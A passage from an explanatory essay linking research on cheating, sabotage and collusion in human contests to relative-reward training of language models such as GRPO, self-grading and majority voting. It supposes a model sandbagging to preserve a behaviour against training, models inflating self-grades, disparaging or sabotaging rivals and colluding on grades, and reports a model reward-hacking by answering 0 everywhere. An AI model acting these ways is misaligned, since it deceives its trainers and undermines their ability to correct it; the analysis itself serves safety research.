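Twenty-three of the designs measured cheating or deception, while most of the others measured donations or generosity. In 26 designs, the immoral act also helped the person to win. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between those 26 designs and the rest, although a large one would be expected if people respond to the gain from a lie. They could have missed a difference because each group had so few designs. Many designs also changed the money along with the competition. In one, participants earned 10 pence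 for each number grid they claimed to have solved, and the competitive version added a 70-pence bonus for claiming more than someone else. The average over the 45 designs therefore mixes the effect of rivalry with the effect of higher stakes.

After a closer look at its own data, one team reported in The Conversation (2023) that people who had lost a guessing game became more dishonest afterwards, by 0.34 standard deviations, while winners didn't change. The team had not set out to test this, and nobody had replicated it when the article appeared. The finding resembles the result for weak performers in the maze tournament, and it suggests that losing may do more than competing to make people dishonest.

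### Motives that a training update lacks

The equality between $W g(0)$ and $b$ doesn't depend on psychology, which is why it reappears in training, where subtracting a group average leaves the incentive to inflate almost unchanged. Nothing in the update corresponds to the motives that Dato and colleagues measured, the desire to win and concern for whoever loses, because summaries sampled from one policy have no interests of their own.

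People in Lyon lied less when they knew their rival couldn't lie. Suspicion of competitors can't affect the summaries in the same way, because the program samples each one without showing it the others. A policy also can't decline to enter, as most of the honest students in Queensland did when they had the choice.

The penalty on drift is roughly equivalent to people's reluctance to lie, but developers set its size, and it applies to any change, honest or not. GRPO also divides by the spread of the grades, so the penalty becomes weaker relative to the reward as the grades become more alike. These experiments give no evidence that people become less reluctant to lie when the competition is close.

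A model trained on human writing might still imitate human contestants and exaggerate from the first sample if its prompt describes a contest. That exaggeration would come from the starting policy, and none of these experiments measures it.

The individual condition is the closest of the three to a training update, because participants could falsify a measure for a payoff but had no rival or victim. About 31 percent of those who rolled low lied for an expected 50 pence. The other 69 percent gave up the money, and many would presumably do so again. But training would push a policy that inflates 31 percent of its grades to inflate a much larger share.

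## Sabotage: lowering the measured performance of others

An agent whose reward depends on a comparison can gain by lowering its rivals' results as well as by raising its own. Suppose eight summaries of one article are all graded 0.6. The table shows how much one summary's reward rises when its own grade goes up or other grades go down. Tied summaries each receive the average of their ranks and split the single prize equally.

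| Change | Absolute reward | Minus average of the others | GRPO | Rank | Single prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own grade rises by 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.65 | 2.00 | 0.875 |
| All seven other grades fall by 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 2.65 | 2.00 | 0.875 |
| One other grade falls by 0.1 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.018 |

Under every relative scheme, lowering all rivals' grades increases reward as much as raising one's own grade by the same amount, because reward depends only on the differences between grades. Under absolute reward, lowering rivals' grades gains nothing. Relative reward therefore adds an incentive for sabotage to any incentive for inflation that remains.

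Sabotage can affect only the measurement, as when a salesperson undercounts a colleague's sales, or it can damage the work itself, as when the salesperson hides the colleague's customer list. In *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of the economic research, Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) give the example of Microsoft, which used to rank its employees against one another. Some employees quietly withheld information from colleagues to keep them from moving up.

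### What sets the amount of sabotage

Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argues that when pay depends on relative results, a smaller pay gap between winners and losers makes uncooperative behaviour less profitable. Lazear concludes that some narrowing of pay within the comparison group is efficient. Personnel managers often defend similar pay for unequal workers on the ground that it prevents discord, but Lazear objects that it might just as easily annoy the better workers.

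Chowdhury and Gürtler write down the condition behind this argument. Let $p_i$ be worker $i$'s chance of winning, $s_{ij}$ the amount of sabotage that $i$ directs at $j$, $W$ the gap between the prizes, and $c_i$ the worker's total cost. Worker $i$ increases the sabotage until

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_{ij}}\,W = \frac{\partial c_i}{\partial s_{ij}}$$

The left side is the gain from a little more sabotage. The right side is the resulting loss to the saboteur, which includes the risk of punishment and the effort of hiding it.

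The earlier model of effort and misreporting can also include sabotage. With two workers and a prize gap of €71, lowering the rival's result by one unit is worth €2, the same as adding a real or false unit to one's own. If sabotage costs as much as misreporting, $s^2/4$, each worker takes 4 units off the other's result. Under the piece rate of €2, neither sabotages the other. In the tournament, each worker's measured result is then 20 real units plus 4 false ones minus the 4 that the rival removes, which comes to 20. The average result therefore looks accurate even though both workers have misreported and sabotaged.

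Halving the prize gap halves sabotage and misreporting to 2 units each, but it also halves real output to 10 units. Even equal pay may not end sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an experiment by Charness and co-authors in which participants earned a fixed wage but learned how they ranked. Some still paid to damage other people's results.

### Why more rivals weaken the incentive

In *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, Konrad (2000) calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon. Better work improves a contestant's position against every rival, while sabotaging one rival improves it only against that rival and benefits all the other contestants just as much. The table applies this to the €71 tournament with a single winner.

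| Contestants | Gain from raising one's own result by a unit | Gain from lowering one rival's result by a unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | €2.00 | €2.00 |
| 4 | €1.83 | €0.61 |
| 6 | €1.50 | €0.30 |

With $n$ equal contestants, lowering one rival's result helps a contestant $1/(n-1)$ as much as raising their own result by the same amount, because they would have to lower the results of all $n-1$ rivals to get the same lead.

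How much sabotage each contestant suffers also depends on the form of the costs. With six contestants and a separate cost of $s^2/4$ for attacking each rival, each contestant takes only 0.6 units from each rival. But everyone has five attackers and so loses 3 units in all, compared with 4 in the two-person contest. If the cost instead depends on a contestant's total sabotage, everyone loses only 0.6 units. When a single act hurts every rival, extra contestants weaken the incentive for sabotage no more than they weaken the incentive to work. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite an experiment with this kind of sabotage in which tournament size made no difference.

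### Prize gaps in the laboratory and in football

*Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) tested Lazear's argument with 336 students. In most groups, one student played an employer and three played workers for 30 rounds. The employer chose the total pay and how much more the winner would get than each of the two losers. Each worker then chose a level of effort, which raised their own output, and a level of sabotage, which lowered the output of both rivals. Luck also raised or lowered each worker's output by up to 60 units.

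Effort $e$ cost $e^2/70$ and sabotage $s$ cost $s^2/20$. Another unit of either raised the chance of winning by 1/120, so a worker who cared only about money would choose $e = 7W/24$ and $s = W/12$. The table compares these predictions with the measured increases over equal pay.

| Prize gap | Effort, predicted | Effort, measured | Sabotage, predicted | Sabotage, measured | Output, predicted | Output, measured |
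|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 14 | 7.1 | 4 | 4.4 | 6 | −1.5 |
| 96 | 28 | 13.4 | 8 | 5.3 | 12 | 2.8 |
| 144 | 42 | 17.6 | 12 | 6.4 | 18 | 4.9 |
| 192 | 56 | 20.9 | 16 | 8.2 | 24 | 4.7 |

Both effort and sabotage rose with the pay gap, but less steeply than the theory predicts. Effort fell further short of the prediction than sabotage did, so wider gaps raised output very little. In the version with neutral wording, average effort was 24.9 under equal pay and 37.9 under tournament pay. Sabotage rose from 5.7 to 11.0, and because two rivals sabotaged each worker, output rose only from 13.6 to 16.0. The employers chose the gaps themselves, so differences between groups may explain part of these results.

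Higher total pay led to more effort but not to less sabotage. When the instructions called the destructive choice "sabotage" instead of giving it a neutral label, its average level fell from 9.5 to 7.1. Employers seemed to anticipate sabotage. They chose tournament pay about 85 percent of the time when sabotage was impossible and 59 percent when it was possible.

Football provides a test outside the laboratory. Leagues that wanted more attacking play raised the reward for a win from two points to three. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, in a paper also called *Sabotage in Tournaments*, compared how teams played in the league with how the same teams played in a competition where the rewards hadn't changed. Teams attacked more, but they also put more effort into stopping their opponents, and the number of goals didn't change.

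A draw still earned one point, so a team that was ahead and let the other side equalize now lost two points instead of one. This fits the finding that teams became more conservative once they were ahead. Del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2010) studied the same rule change in Spain and found that winning teams became more likely to have a player sent off.

The football evidence depends on what counts as sabotage. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta's measures included the number of defenders as well as yellow cards, but fielding another defender is a legitimate way to play. Yellow cards and sendings-off are closer to sabotage in the usual sense.

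### Colleagues who mark each other's work

One way to stop people from inflating their own results is to let colleagues report them instead. *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007) shows that colleagues who are also rivals can under-report each other's results.

The 160 students worked in groups of eight. For 30 minutes they completed form letters, printed them and put them in hand-addressed envelopes. Each student then counted the envelopes in every other student's box and graded the quality of one of them from 0 to 1. A supervisor did the same. A postal worker with no stake in the outcome later counted and graded the work independently.

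Under the piece rate, students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. In the tournament, the most productive student also got a $25 bonus. One version of the tournament counted only the supervisor's marks, while the other used the average of the marks from the supervisor and the seven other students.

| Average per student | Piece rate | Tournament, only supervisor's marks count | Tournament, peers' marks count too |
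|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes produced | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Output adjusted for quality, by the postal worker | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Output adjusted for quality, by peers | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

When peers' marks counted, students undervalued each other's output by about a fifth. A student who gave a rival zero instead of an honest 10 lowered that rival's result by 1.25 envelopes. Doing this to all seven rivals improved the student's standing as much as about two extra minutes of work. But only nine reports gave a rival a count of zero.

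Most students preferred to lower the quality grade, where a low mark is easier to excuse. They graded the quality of an equally productive rival's work about 0.19 lower than the postal worker did. When only the supervisor's marks counted, they still graded it about 0.10 too low, although this gained them nothing. Under the piece rate, they graded it about 0.04 too high.

The threat of sabotage also reduced output. Students produced fewer envelopes in the tournament with peer marking than under the piece rate, although the tournament offered an extra $25. Only 60 percent of students expected their colleagues to count their output correctly. Once Carpenter and colleagues allowed for these expectations, the drop in quality-adjusted output disappeared. But students stated their expectations after marking each other, so some may have assumed that others had done what they had just done themselves.

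Peer marking therefore replaced an incentive to report too high with an incentive to report too low. The piece-rate results suggest that competition between the markers caused the low marks, since similar students marked each other slightly generously when they weren't competing.

### Inflating one's own result or lowering the opponent's

In *Unethical Behavior and Group Identity in Contests*, Benistant and Villeval (2019) compare lying to raise one's own score with lying to lower an opponent's. In Lyon, 192 people played 16 rounds against changing opponents. In each round, players decoded letters into numbers for 30 seconds, and then the computer drew a random number from −5 to 5 for each player. A player's final score was the number of letters decoded plus the random number, and the chance of winning was the player's share of the two scores combined. Players reported their own random number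 in half the rounds and their opponent's in the other half.

When a lie could help them, players overstated their own number 27.5 percent of the time and understated their opponent's 27.4 percent. In a second version, the researchers first divided people into groups by their taste in paintings, and the rates were 32.5 and 31.4 percent. Players didn't lie any less against members of their own group. Of all the participants, 77 told both kinds of lie, 12 lied only about their own number, and 14 lied only about their opponent's. More than four fifths of the lies were as large as the rules allowed.

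This near-equality is a little surprising, because a large lie about the opponent raised the chance of winning more than an equally large lie about oneself. Suppose both players decode seven letters and draw a zero. Claiming a 5 for oneself raises the chance of winning from 50 to 63 percent (12/19), while reporting −5 for the opponent raises it to 78 percent (7/9). The larger gain may have offset some people's greater reluctance to lower an opponent's score, or people may not have noticed the difference.

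In a further test, where the experimenters could not know the true numbers, players inflated their own results by more than they lowered their opponents', which supports the idea of reluctance. Benistant and Villeval calculate that the main experiment had only a 30 percent chance of detecting a small difference, so it could have missed one.

### Anonymous ratings in a design contest

On Threadless, an online community, designers entered T-shirt designs in weekly contests for cash prizes. Members rated the designs anonymously from 0 to 5 stars, and the company usually chose the winners from the top-rated designs. Designers could rate their rivals' entries and their own. Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, analysed 38 million ratings that 75,000 designers gave over ten years. They compared the ratings each designer gave in weeks with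 and without an entry in the contest. They also compared competitors' ratings of a design with those from designers who weren't competing that week.

Most Threadless designers inflated their self-evaluations. About three quarters rated their own entries, and 97 percent of those ratings were five stars, while the average rating for other people's designs was 1.8. Part of this may be sincere pride, but designers rated their own entries sooner when Threadless began to drop poorly rated designs early, which suggests that they were also trying to influence the result.

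Sabotage was much less common. On average, competitors were slightly less likely than non-competitors to give a design zero stars. However, the most skilled designers were up to 6 percentage points more likely to give zero stars to other highly skilled designers when competing against them. After the prize doubled from $500 to $1,000, zero ratings for rivals rose by 2.2 percentage points, as Lazear's argument predicts. Even then, competitors remained more lenient on average than non-competitors.

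Sabotage nevertheless affected the results more. Riedl and colleagues estimate that removing the self-ratings would have changed the top-rated design in 1.4 percent of contests, while removing the sabotage would have changed it in 12 percent. Each design received about 250 ratings, so a designer who gave their own design 5 stars instead of 1.8 raised its average by only about 0.013 stars. Most rivals did the same, so much of this gain cancelled out. Competition for a prize therefore didn't stop designers from inflating their self-evaluations, but it made the inflation nearly harmless to the ranking. Sabotage didn't cancel out because it fell mainly on the strongest designs.

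An earlier version of the study, *Strategic Behavior in Contests with Ability Heterogeneous Agents* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2019), found more sabotage in larger contests, the opposite of what Konrad's argument predicts. Competitors' tendency to give zero stars was only 0.8 percentage points higher in the largest contests than in the smallest. Sabotage may have persisted partly because a zero rating takes one click, so even a tiny gain can be worth the effort.

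The tendency to attack the strongest rival could discourage inflation. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an experiment by Gürtler and co-authors in which contestants sabotaged whoever was leading before the final round, and the prospect of sabotage made people work less hard early on. An inflated claim can also make an agent look like the leader. Male bowerbirds, for instance, do more damage to rivals' nests that carry an exaggerated number of berries. An agent that expects such attacks might do better with a modest claim, at least until it is too late for rivals to respond. These experiments didn't test whether people make more modest claims to avoid sabotage.

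### When the incentive exists in model training

In training, an output can gain from sabotage only if its text or actions can change another output's reward. The earlier calculation for mean subtraction assumed that they couldn't. Without that assumption, the expected contribution of output $i$ to the update is

$$\mathbb{E}[(r_i-\bar r)\,s_i] = \left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right)\mathbb{E}[r_i s_i] - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{E}[r_j s_i]$$

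As before, $s_i$ is the direction that makes output $i$ more likely, not an amount of sabotage. The minus sign before the sum means that training favours outputs that lower the others' rewards. An update that credits each output only with its own reward has no such term.

In the self-grading example, this sum is zero because nothing in one summary can lower another's grade. The same is true when a checker or judge scores each answer separately. In both cases, GRPO creates no incentive for sabotage, even though its advantages are relative.

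The sum can differ from zero when a judge reads several answers together, as in *Tournament-GRPO* and *ArenaRL*. An answer could include a warning such as "any solution that reaches a different total has made an error", which might lower the judge's opinion of the others. The model writes each answer without seeing the rest, so it can only learn attacks that work against typical rivals. Direct comparison gives the model more ways to influence the judge, but if the judge only picks the better of two answers, winning by disparaging the other earns the same reward as winning by self-praise.

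Konrad's argument also applies to these groups. With mean subtraction in a group of eight, lowering one rival's reward by 0.1 helps a response a seventh as much as raising its own by 0.1. Each of the six bystanders gains as much as the saboteur, so the update also reinforces their text, whatever it contains. Pairwise comparison provides the clearest incentive for sabotage, because a group of two has no bystanders and lowering the rival's reward helps as much as raising one's own.

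Agents that act in a shared environment can harm each other without persuading anyone. Suppose five coding agents use the same computer, and their reward depends on who passes the most tests. An agent that fills up the disk may make the other four fail. The agent gains nothing from this under absolute reward, but under a rank scheme it could move from last place to first. If it fills the disk by accident and then ranks first, the training update still makes the same actions more likely. Giving each agent its own copy of the environment removes the opportunity.

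Models that grade each other are in much the same position as the students with the envelopes. Suppose eight models each receive the average of the grades from the other seven, and every honest grade would be 0.6. A model that gives every rival zero lowers each rival's average by about 0.09. If all eight do this, every average is zero and contains no information about the work, just as when every model gives itself a perfect grade.

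Mutual grading creates an incentive to mark others down only if training reinforces the grader's verdicts and the grader competes with the models it grades. In Zhou's self-judging experiments, training reinforced only the answers, so the judge got no reward for a harsh verdict. A grader that isn't competing has no reason to mark anyone down either, as with Threadless designers in the weeks when they had no entry. In other set-ups, organizers can arrange the contest so that competitors gain nothing by harming an opponent.

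Some attacks on a rival's score make it more accurate. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that a politician who exposes an opponent's lie helps voters and discourages lying. Models that compete before a judge could expose each other's inflated self-evaluations, which they would have no reason to do under absolute reward. If a rival claims 0.9 for work worth 0.4, a convincing criticism could lower its score by 0.5. But if the rival honestly claims 0.4, a false accusation could still lower its score by up to 0.4. Competition therefore rewards true and false criticism almost equally unless the judge can tell them apart.

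## Collusion: agreeing not to compete

Rivals in a tournament can agree not to compete instead of damaging one another's results. The prizes are fixed, so if every contestant works half as hard and exaggerates half as much, the employer pays out the same money and everyone keeps the same chance of winning with less effort. But any one of them could then win far more often by breaking the agreement while the others keep to it.

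### What an agreement is worth

In the €71 tournament from earlier, ignoring sabotage, each of the two workers wins half the time and bears costs of €20 for effort and €4 for the discomfort of lying. If both stopped working and lying, each would still win half the time and would save €24. The table shows each worker's expected earnings above the loser's prize, minus these costs.

| Agreement | Each earns if both keep it | One earns by breaking it once | Weight on the next round needed to keep it |
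|---|---|---|---|
| None, both work and lie | €11.50 | | |
| No lying | €15.50 | €19.40 | 0.49 |
| No lying and no work | €35.50 | €51.40 | 0.40 |

If the workers meet only once, both agreements fail, because breaking them pays more than keeping them. Repetition changes this. Suppose the tournament takes place every week, and once either worker breaks the agreement, both compete from then on. Let $\gamma$ be the weight that a worker gives to next week's earnings relative to this week's. Keeping the agreement is then better if

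$$\gamma \ge \frac{\text{earnings from breaking it} - \text{earnings from keeping it}}{\text{earnings from breaking it} - \text{earnings without it}}$$

The last column gives this threshold. An employer would welcome an agreement to stop lying, but it saves each worker only €4. An agreement to stop both lying and working saves six times as much and is a little easier to sustain. Workers under relative pay therefore have a reason to agree on honest reports, but a stronger reason to agree to stop working too, which is worse for the employer.

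Larger groups make such agreements harder to keep. With six contestants, one winner and the same prize gap, the threshold for sustaining an agreement to do nothing rises from 0.40 to about 0.65, because whoever breaks it takes a prize that would otherwise have gone to one of the six by luck.

The contestants also need to see one another's effort. An idle worker loses half the time to an equally idle rival, and about 85 percent of the time to one who has secretly broken the agreement. If the contestants learn only who won, a single loss is weak evidence of cheating. Somebody loses every week, so if workers retaliated after any loss, the agreement would end in the first week.

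Sharing the prize avoids this problem. If the winner hands the loser half of the €71 gap, both end up with the same amount whoever wins, so neither has a reason to work or lie. The workers need to make sure the winner pays, but they don't need to observe effort. Handing over a quarter of the gap would halve the remaining gap, which would also halve both work and misreporting.

Economists noticed the problem soon after Lazear and Rosen's paper. In 1984, Dilip Mookherjee showed that a pay scheme can make hard work an equilibrium and still leave a second equilibrium in which all the workers slack and are better off. The workers can sustain the second equilibrium without threats if each expects the others to slack. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom later studied side contracts between workers. If workers can observe one another's effort and enforce their agreements, the employer in effect faces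 a single team, and paying its members to beat each other achieves little.

An agreement between only some of the contestants takes reward from the rest. Models that grade their rivals have a reason to mark them down, but two of them could agree to give each other high grades. In the earlier group of eight models with honest grades of 0.6, suppose two partners give each other 1. Their averages rise to about 0.66 while the others stay at 0.60. Under GRPO, that small lead gives each partner an advantage of 1.73 and each outsider −0.58.

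### Fruit pickers who held back

The best-known evidence of workplace collusion comes from a British fruit farm that switched from paying its pickers by relative performance to paying them a piece rate. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, found that the average worker was at least 50 percent more productive under the piece rate.

Under the relative scheme, a worker's pay depended on the ratio of their own productivity to the average on the field:

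$$\text{pay}_i = W\,\frac{y_i}{\bar y}$$

Here $y_i$ is the worker's output per hour, $\bar y$ is the average, and $W$ is what an average worker earns. Suppose 40 people each pick 10 kilos an hour and earn £5. If one picks an extra kilo, that worker gains about 49 pence and each of the other 39 loses just over a penny. The losses add up to the gain because total pay is fixed. If everyone picks half as much, everyone still earns £5.

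Bandiera and colleagues conclude that the pickers partly took into account the money they cost their colleagues, which purely selfish pickers would ignore. A short calculation from the 50 percent gap suggests that they treated each pound their colleagues lost as a loss of about 56 pence to themselves. This assumes that the burden of effort rises with the square of output and that hourly earnings are the same under both schemes.

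Under relative pay, the pickers held back more when they worked alongside friends. Under the piece rate, where nobody's effort affected anyone else's pay, working with friends made no difference to productivity. The whole farm changed schemes at the same point in the season, so a riper crop could explain part of the overall rise in productivity, but it wouldn't explain why working with friends mattered only under relative pay.

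Workers also held back only where they could see one another. The restraint disappeared among plants tall enough to hide the neighbouring rows. If the pickers had simply cared about their friends' earnings, they would have held back there too. Their behaviour looks more like an agreement that each person kept because others were watching. An agreement to evaluate oneself honestly would also depend on people monitoring one another, which may be harder because a colleague can see how fast someone picks but not how far a self-evaluation is from the truth.

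### An exam that nobody sat

Peter Fröhlich, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, graded his exams relative to the best mark. If the top score was 36 out of 40, that student received 100 percent and everyone else's score was divided by 36. At the end of 2012, all the students in three of his programming courses boycotted the final. The highest mark in each course was zero, so by his rule everyone had the highest mark and received an A. The blog post *Prisoner's dilemma, exam grading, and social media* (2013) reproduces much of a news report on the boycott.

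When every score is zero, dividing by the top score gives 0/0, so the result depends on how the rules define that case. GRPO gives every output an advantage of zero, whereas Fröhlich's rule gave everyone full marks.

This made staying away an equilibrium. If nobody else sits the exam, a student who also stays away gets 100 percent. A student who sits it and answers one question correctly gets the top mark, and so also gets 100 percent, but gains nothing for the extra effort. The game therefore isn't quite the prisoner's dilemma named in the post's title.

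The boycott was fragile because one person with one correct answer would have reduced everyone outside from 100 percent to zero. Suppose a student expects to score 70 percent of the top mark in an ordinary exam and regards the effort as worth 5 points. Let $q$ be the chance that at least one classmate goes in. The student's expected results are

$$\text{stay out: } 100(1-q), \qquad \text{go in: } 100(1-q) + 70q - 5$$

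Going in is better once $q$ exceeds 5/70, or about 7 percent. In a class of 40, each of the other 39 students would need at least a 99.8 percent chance of staying away for staying away to be the better choice. In a class of five, each of the other four would need at least a 98 percent chance.

The students dealt with this risk in two ways. They used a shared online spreadsheet to record who had agreed to take part, and one organizer, Andrew Kelly, said that social networks gave them "100 percent confidence that you have 100 percent of the people on board". They also waited outside the exam room, ready to go in if anyone else did. A student who broke the agreement would then have competed against the whole class in an ordinary exam instead of getting an automatic top mark. Waiting also protected those who kept the agreement, since they could still sit the exam. After 20 or 30 minutes Fröhlich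 gave up and everyone left.

A commenter on the post guessed that the organizers first approached the few students most likely to get the top marks. This makes some sense, because a student certain of a perfect score would get 100 percent with or without a boycott, and so has the least to gain from one. A weaker student who broke the boycott alone would expect the stronger ones to follow.

Without that kind of organization, the same incentive can fail to produce collusion for years. Dan Chambliss, a sociologist at Hamilton College, offered his introductory classes an A for everyone if nobody came to the final. If anyone came, that person would get the grade they earned and everyone else would fail. Werner (2021), in *The Students' Dilemma*, recalls that students turned up for seven years in a row, mostly because they didn't think Chambliss was serious. In the eighth year, Werner helped organize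 the class, and nobody came.

Fröhlich honoured the grades, then changed the rule so that everyone gets 0 percent if everyone has zero points. If all the others stay away, a student now gets 100 percent by going in and zero by staying away, so staying away together is no longer an equilibrium.

### Can samples from one policy collude?

The students needed messages, a way to watch one another and a reason to trust each other. Summaries sampled from one policy have none of these, and no summary carries over into the next round, so there is no later chance to reward cooperation or punish defection.

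The algebra of the update also rules out a reward for acting together. Suppose all eight summaries in a group share some habit, such as lazy writing or generous grading. Let $c$ be the part of the update direction that makes the shared habit more likely, and $d_i$ the part specific to summary $i$. The update for the group is proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,(c + d_i) = c\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i + \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i d_i = \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i d_i$$

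The term with $c$ drops out because the advantages sum to zero. This holds for leave-one-out, mean subtraction, GRPO and the rank scheme. The update therefore neither strengthens nor weakens the shared habit.

A summary that departs from the habit does change the update. If seven summaries are lazy, one is good, and an outside checker sets the rewards, the good one gets a positive advantage and good writing becomes more common. Training therefore reinforces a departure that earns a higher reward. This prevents an agreement to be lazy, but when self-grades are the reward, it also prevents an agreement to be honest, because the one summary with an inflated grade gets the positive advantage.

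A model that can recognize it is being trained might act to preserve a behaviour that training would remove. It can't use the group to raise all its advantages, but it can make them all zero by producing outputs that earn the same reward. For instance, it could write a deliberately weak summary every time. This would require no communication between samples, because they come from the same model and prompt. The update rule can't have taught the model to do this to raise the joint reward, so the tendency would have to come from somewhere else.

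Such a plan would be about as fragile as the boycott. If 1 percent of outputs slip and show the model's real ability, about 8 percent of groups of eight and 47 percent of groups of 64 contain a slip. GRPO would strongly reinforce those slips.

### Rewards for agreement

Some training methods compare outputs without making them compete. In majority voting, the program samples several answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it. The method needs no answer key, and it is a form of self-evaluation because the model's own answers determine which of them count as right.

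In a tournament with a single prize, an output gains when the others do worse, so an agreement not to compete needs repetition and mutual observation to last. Majority voting rewards an output for agreeing with the others, and all of them can receive the full reward at once. Since a dissenting answer receives nothing, no output gains by deviating, and the agreement holds without repetition or observation.

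The advantages still sum to zero, but the zero-sum argument covers only groups that are already unanimous. In a divided group, majority answers get positive advantages and minority answers get negative ones. If five of eight answers say 12 and three say 15, GRPO gives each 12 an advantage of 0.77 and each 15 an advantage of −1.29, so 12 becomes more common whether or not it is right.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates the average push for a question with two possible answers and groups of three. If the model gives the first answer with probability $p$, the push towards it under absolute reward is

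$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

At $p = 0.6$ this is 0.048, and at $p = 0.4$ it is −0.048, so the model moves towards whichever answer it already prefers. Mean subtraction multiplies $F$ by two thirds and GRPO multiplies it by $\sqrt 2$, so in groups of three, normalization changes how fast the answers converge but not which one they converge on. In larger groups, the three versions of $F$ have somewhat different shapes, but all of them still push the model towards the current majority answer.

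### The same answer to every problem

For a single question, the worst result of majority voting is that the model settles on its usual mistake. Over many questions, the model can learn to give the same answer to all of them. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with GRPO and majority voting. Its results improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 it was answering 0 regardless of the problem and earning the full reward of 1.

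The model could still solve problems correctly. On a problem about how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, its reasoning reached the correct 68.4 grams, but it gave 0 as its final answer. On a problem about a spinning wheel, it derived the correct formula for the maximum speed and again answered 0. A fixed answer always wins the vote, while samples that solve each problem afresh may disagree.

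A model can start to learn a fixed answer on hard problems, where its sampled answers often disagree. If two of eight answers are 0 and the other six all differ from each other, 0 wins the vote and each of those two answers gets an advantage of 1.73.

Majority voting improved only the models that had extra training in mathematics before the experiment. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at maths while its reward rose. Majority voting did help a basic version of the Llama model after Rahman and colleagues trained it on 43,500 maths problems with worked reasoning, but not after they trained it on the final solutions alone.

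They also tested a reward called self-certainty, which measures how strongly the model favours particular next words over the rest of its vocabulary. This is closer to a confidence report than a vote is, because each answer gets its own score. GRPO normalized these scores within groups of eight, but performance still collapsed in every setting. Even the maths-trained model, which had stayed stable under majority voting, lasted only about 200 steps.

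### Why more problems can make it worse

Ding cites experiments by He and colleagues in which training on up to 128 problems was stable, but training on 512 or more consistently led to gaming. This is odd because more data usually makes training safer.

Ding's explanation is that problems share parameters. Suppose each problem has two possible answers, and let $z_i$ measure how strongly the model prefers one of them on problem $i$, with zero meaning no preference. Part of this preference is specific to the problem, and part comes from a bias that affects every problem, such as a liking for a certain answer. With $N$ problems, the preference changes at the rate

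$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}\,F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\langle F\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\lambda$ is how strongly the shared bias affects each problem, and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second doesn't, because every problem contributes to the shared bias.

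If the model leans one way on half the problems and the other way on the rest, the average push is zero and it settles on an answer to each problem separately. But random sampling always creates a slight imbalance. While the model gives its preferred answer less than about 79 percent of the time, a small shared bias reinforces itself. Above that level, the bias shrinks. Collapse therefore depends on whether the shared bias grows large enough to override the model's separate preferences before they settle. With more problems, each takes longer to settle, so the bias has more time to grow.

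The critical number of problems is roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \,\ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial imbalance, $a$ is the initial strength of the preferences, and $F^*$ is the push at the edge of the undecided range. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and the model initially giving its preferred answer 62 percent of the time, Ding's simulations put the threshold at about 536 problems. Below it, the reward rose and accuracy stayed near its starting level. Above it, every problem ended with the same answer, and accuracy fell to chance.

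Ding also trained a small Transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Collapse was more common when there were more problems and when the starting model was less confident. Ding then redesigned the network so that swapping the two halves of the input always reversed its preference. This design cancels out any bias towards one answer, and no run collapsed. When Ding put a shared bias back in, collapse returned. This is good evidence for the mechanism, at least in a small network.

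The theory was less accurate at predicting which networks would collapse. Its predictions from the starting network were right in 71 percent of cases, and most of the errors underestimated the risk. In one condition, the theory predicted almost no risk, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Rewarding the network for using both answers equally often stopped it from giving one answer to everything, but it sorted the inputs by a pattern unrelated to the sums, and accuracy still fell to chance.

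Rahman and colleagues used 1,024 problems in their majority-vote experiments, well within the range that He and colleagues found unstable. The maths-trained models that survived probably began with more settled answers, which would fit Ding's account. However, Rahman and colleagues didn't vary the number of problems under this reward.

### Why majority voting often works anyway

Wrong majority votes do less damage early in training than one might expect. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) used five models and maths problems to compare the updates that majority voting and an answer key would produce from the same samples. The two updates often pointed in quite different directions for a single problem, but when summed over many problems, their estimated directions were the same within the margin of error.

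The reason is again that problems share parameters. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own update accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answers to it, and the rest comes from updates on other problems. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, but the combined majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of them. The updates from wrong votes pointed in unrelated directions and largely cancelled, while those from correct votes reinforced one another.

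Wilson and colleagues tested this by reversing some of the correct rewards, either at random or by length. The length rule reversed the rewards of the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones. The table shows how closely the expected update matched the correct one, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and a negative number means partly opposed.

| Share of rewards reversed | Reversed at random | Reversed by length |
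|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

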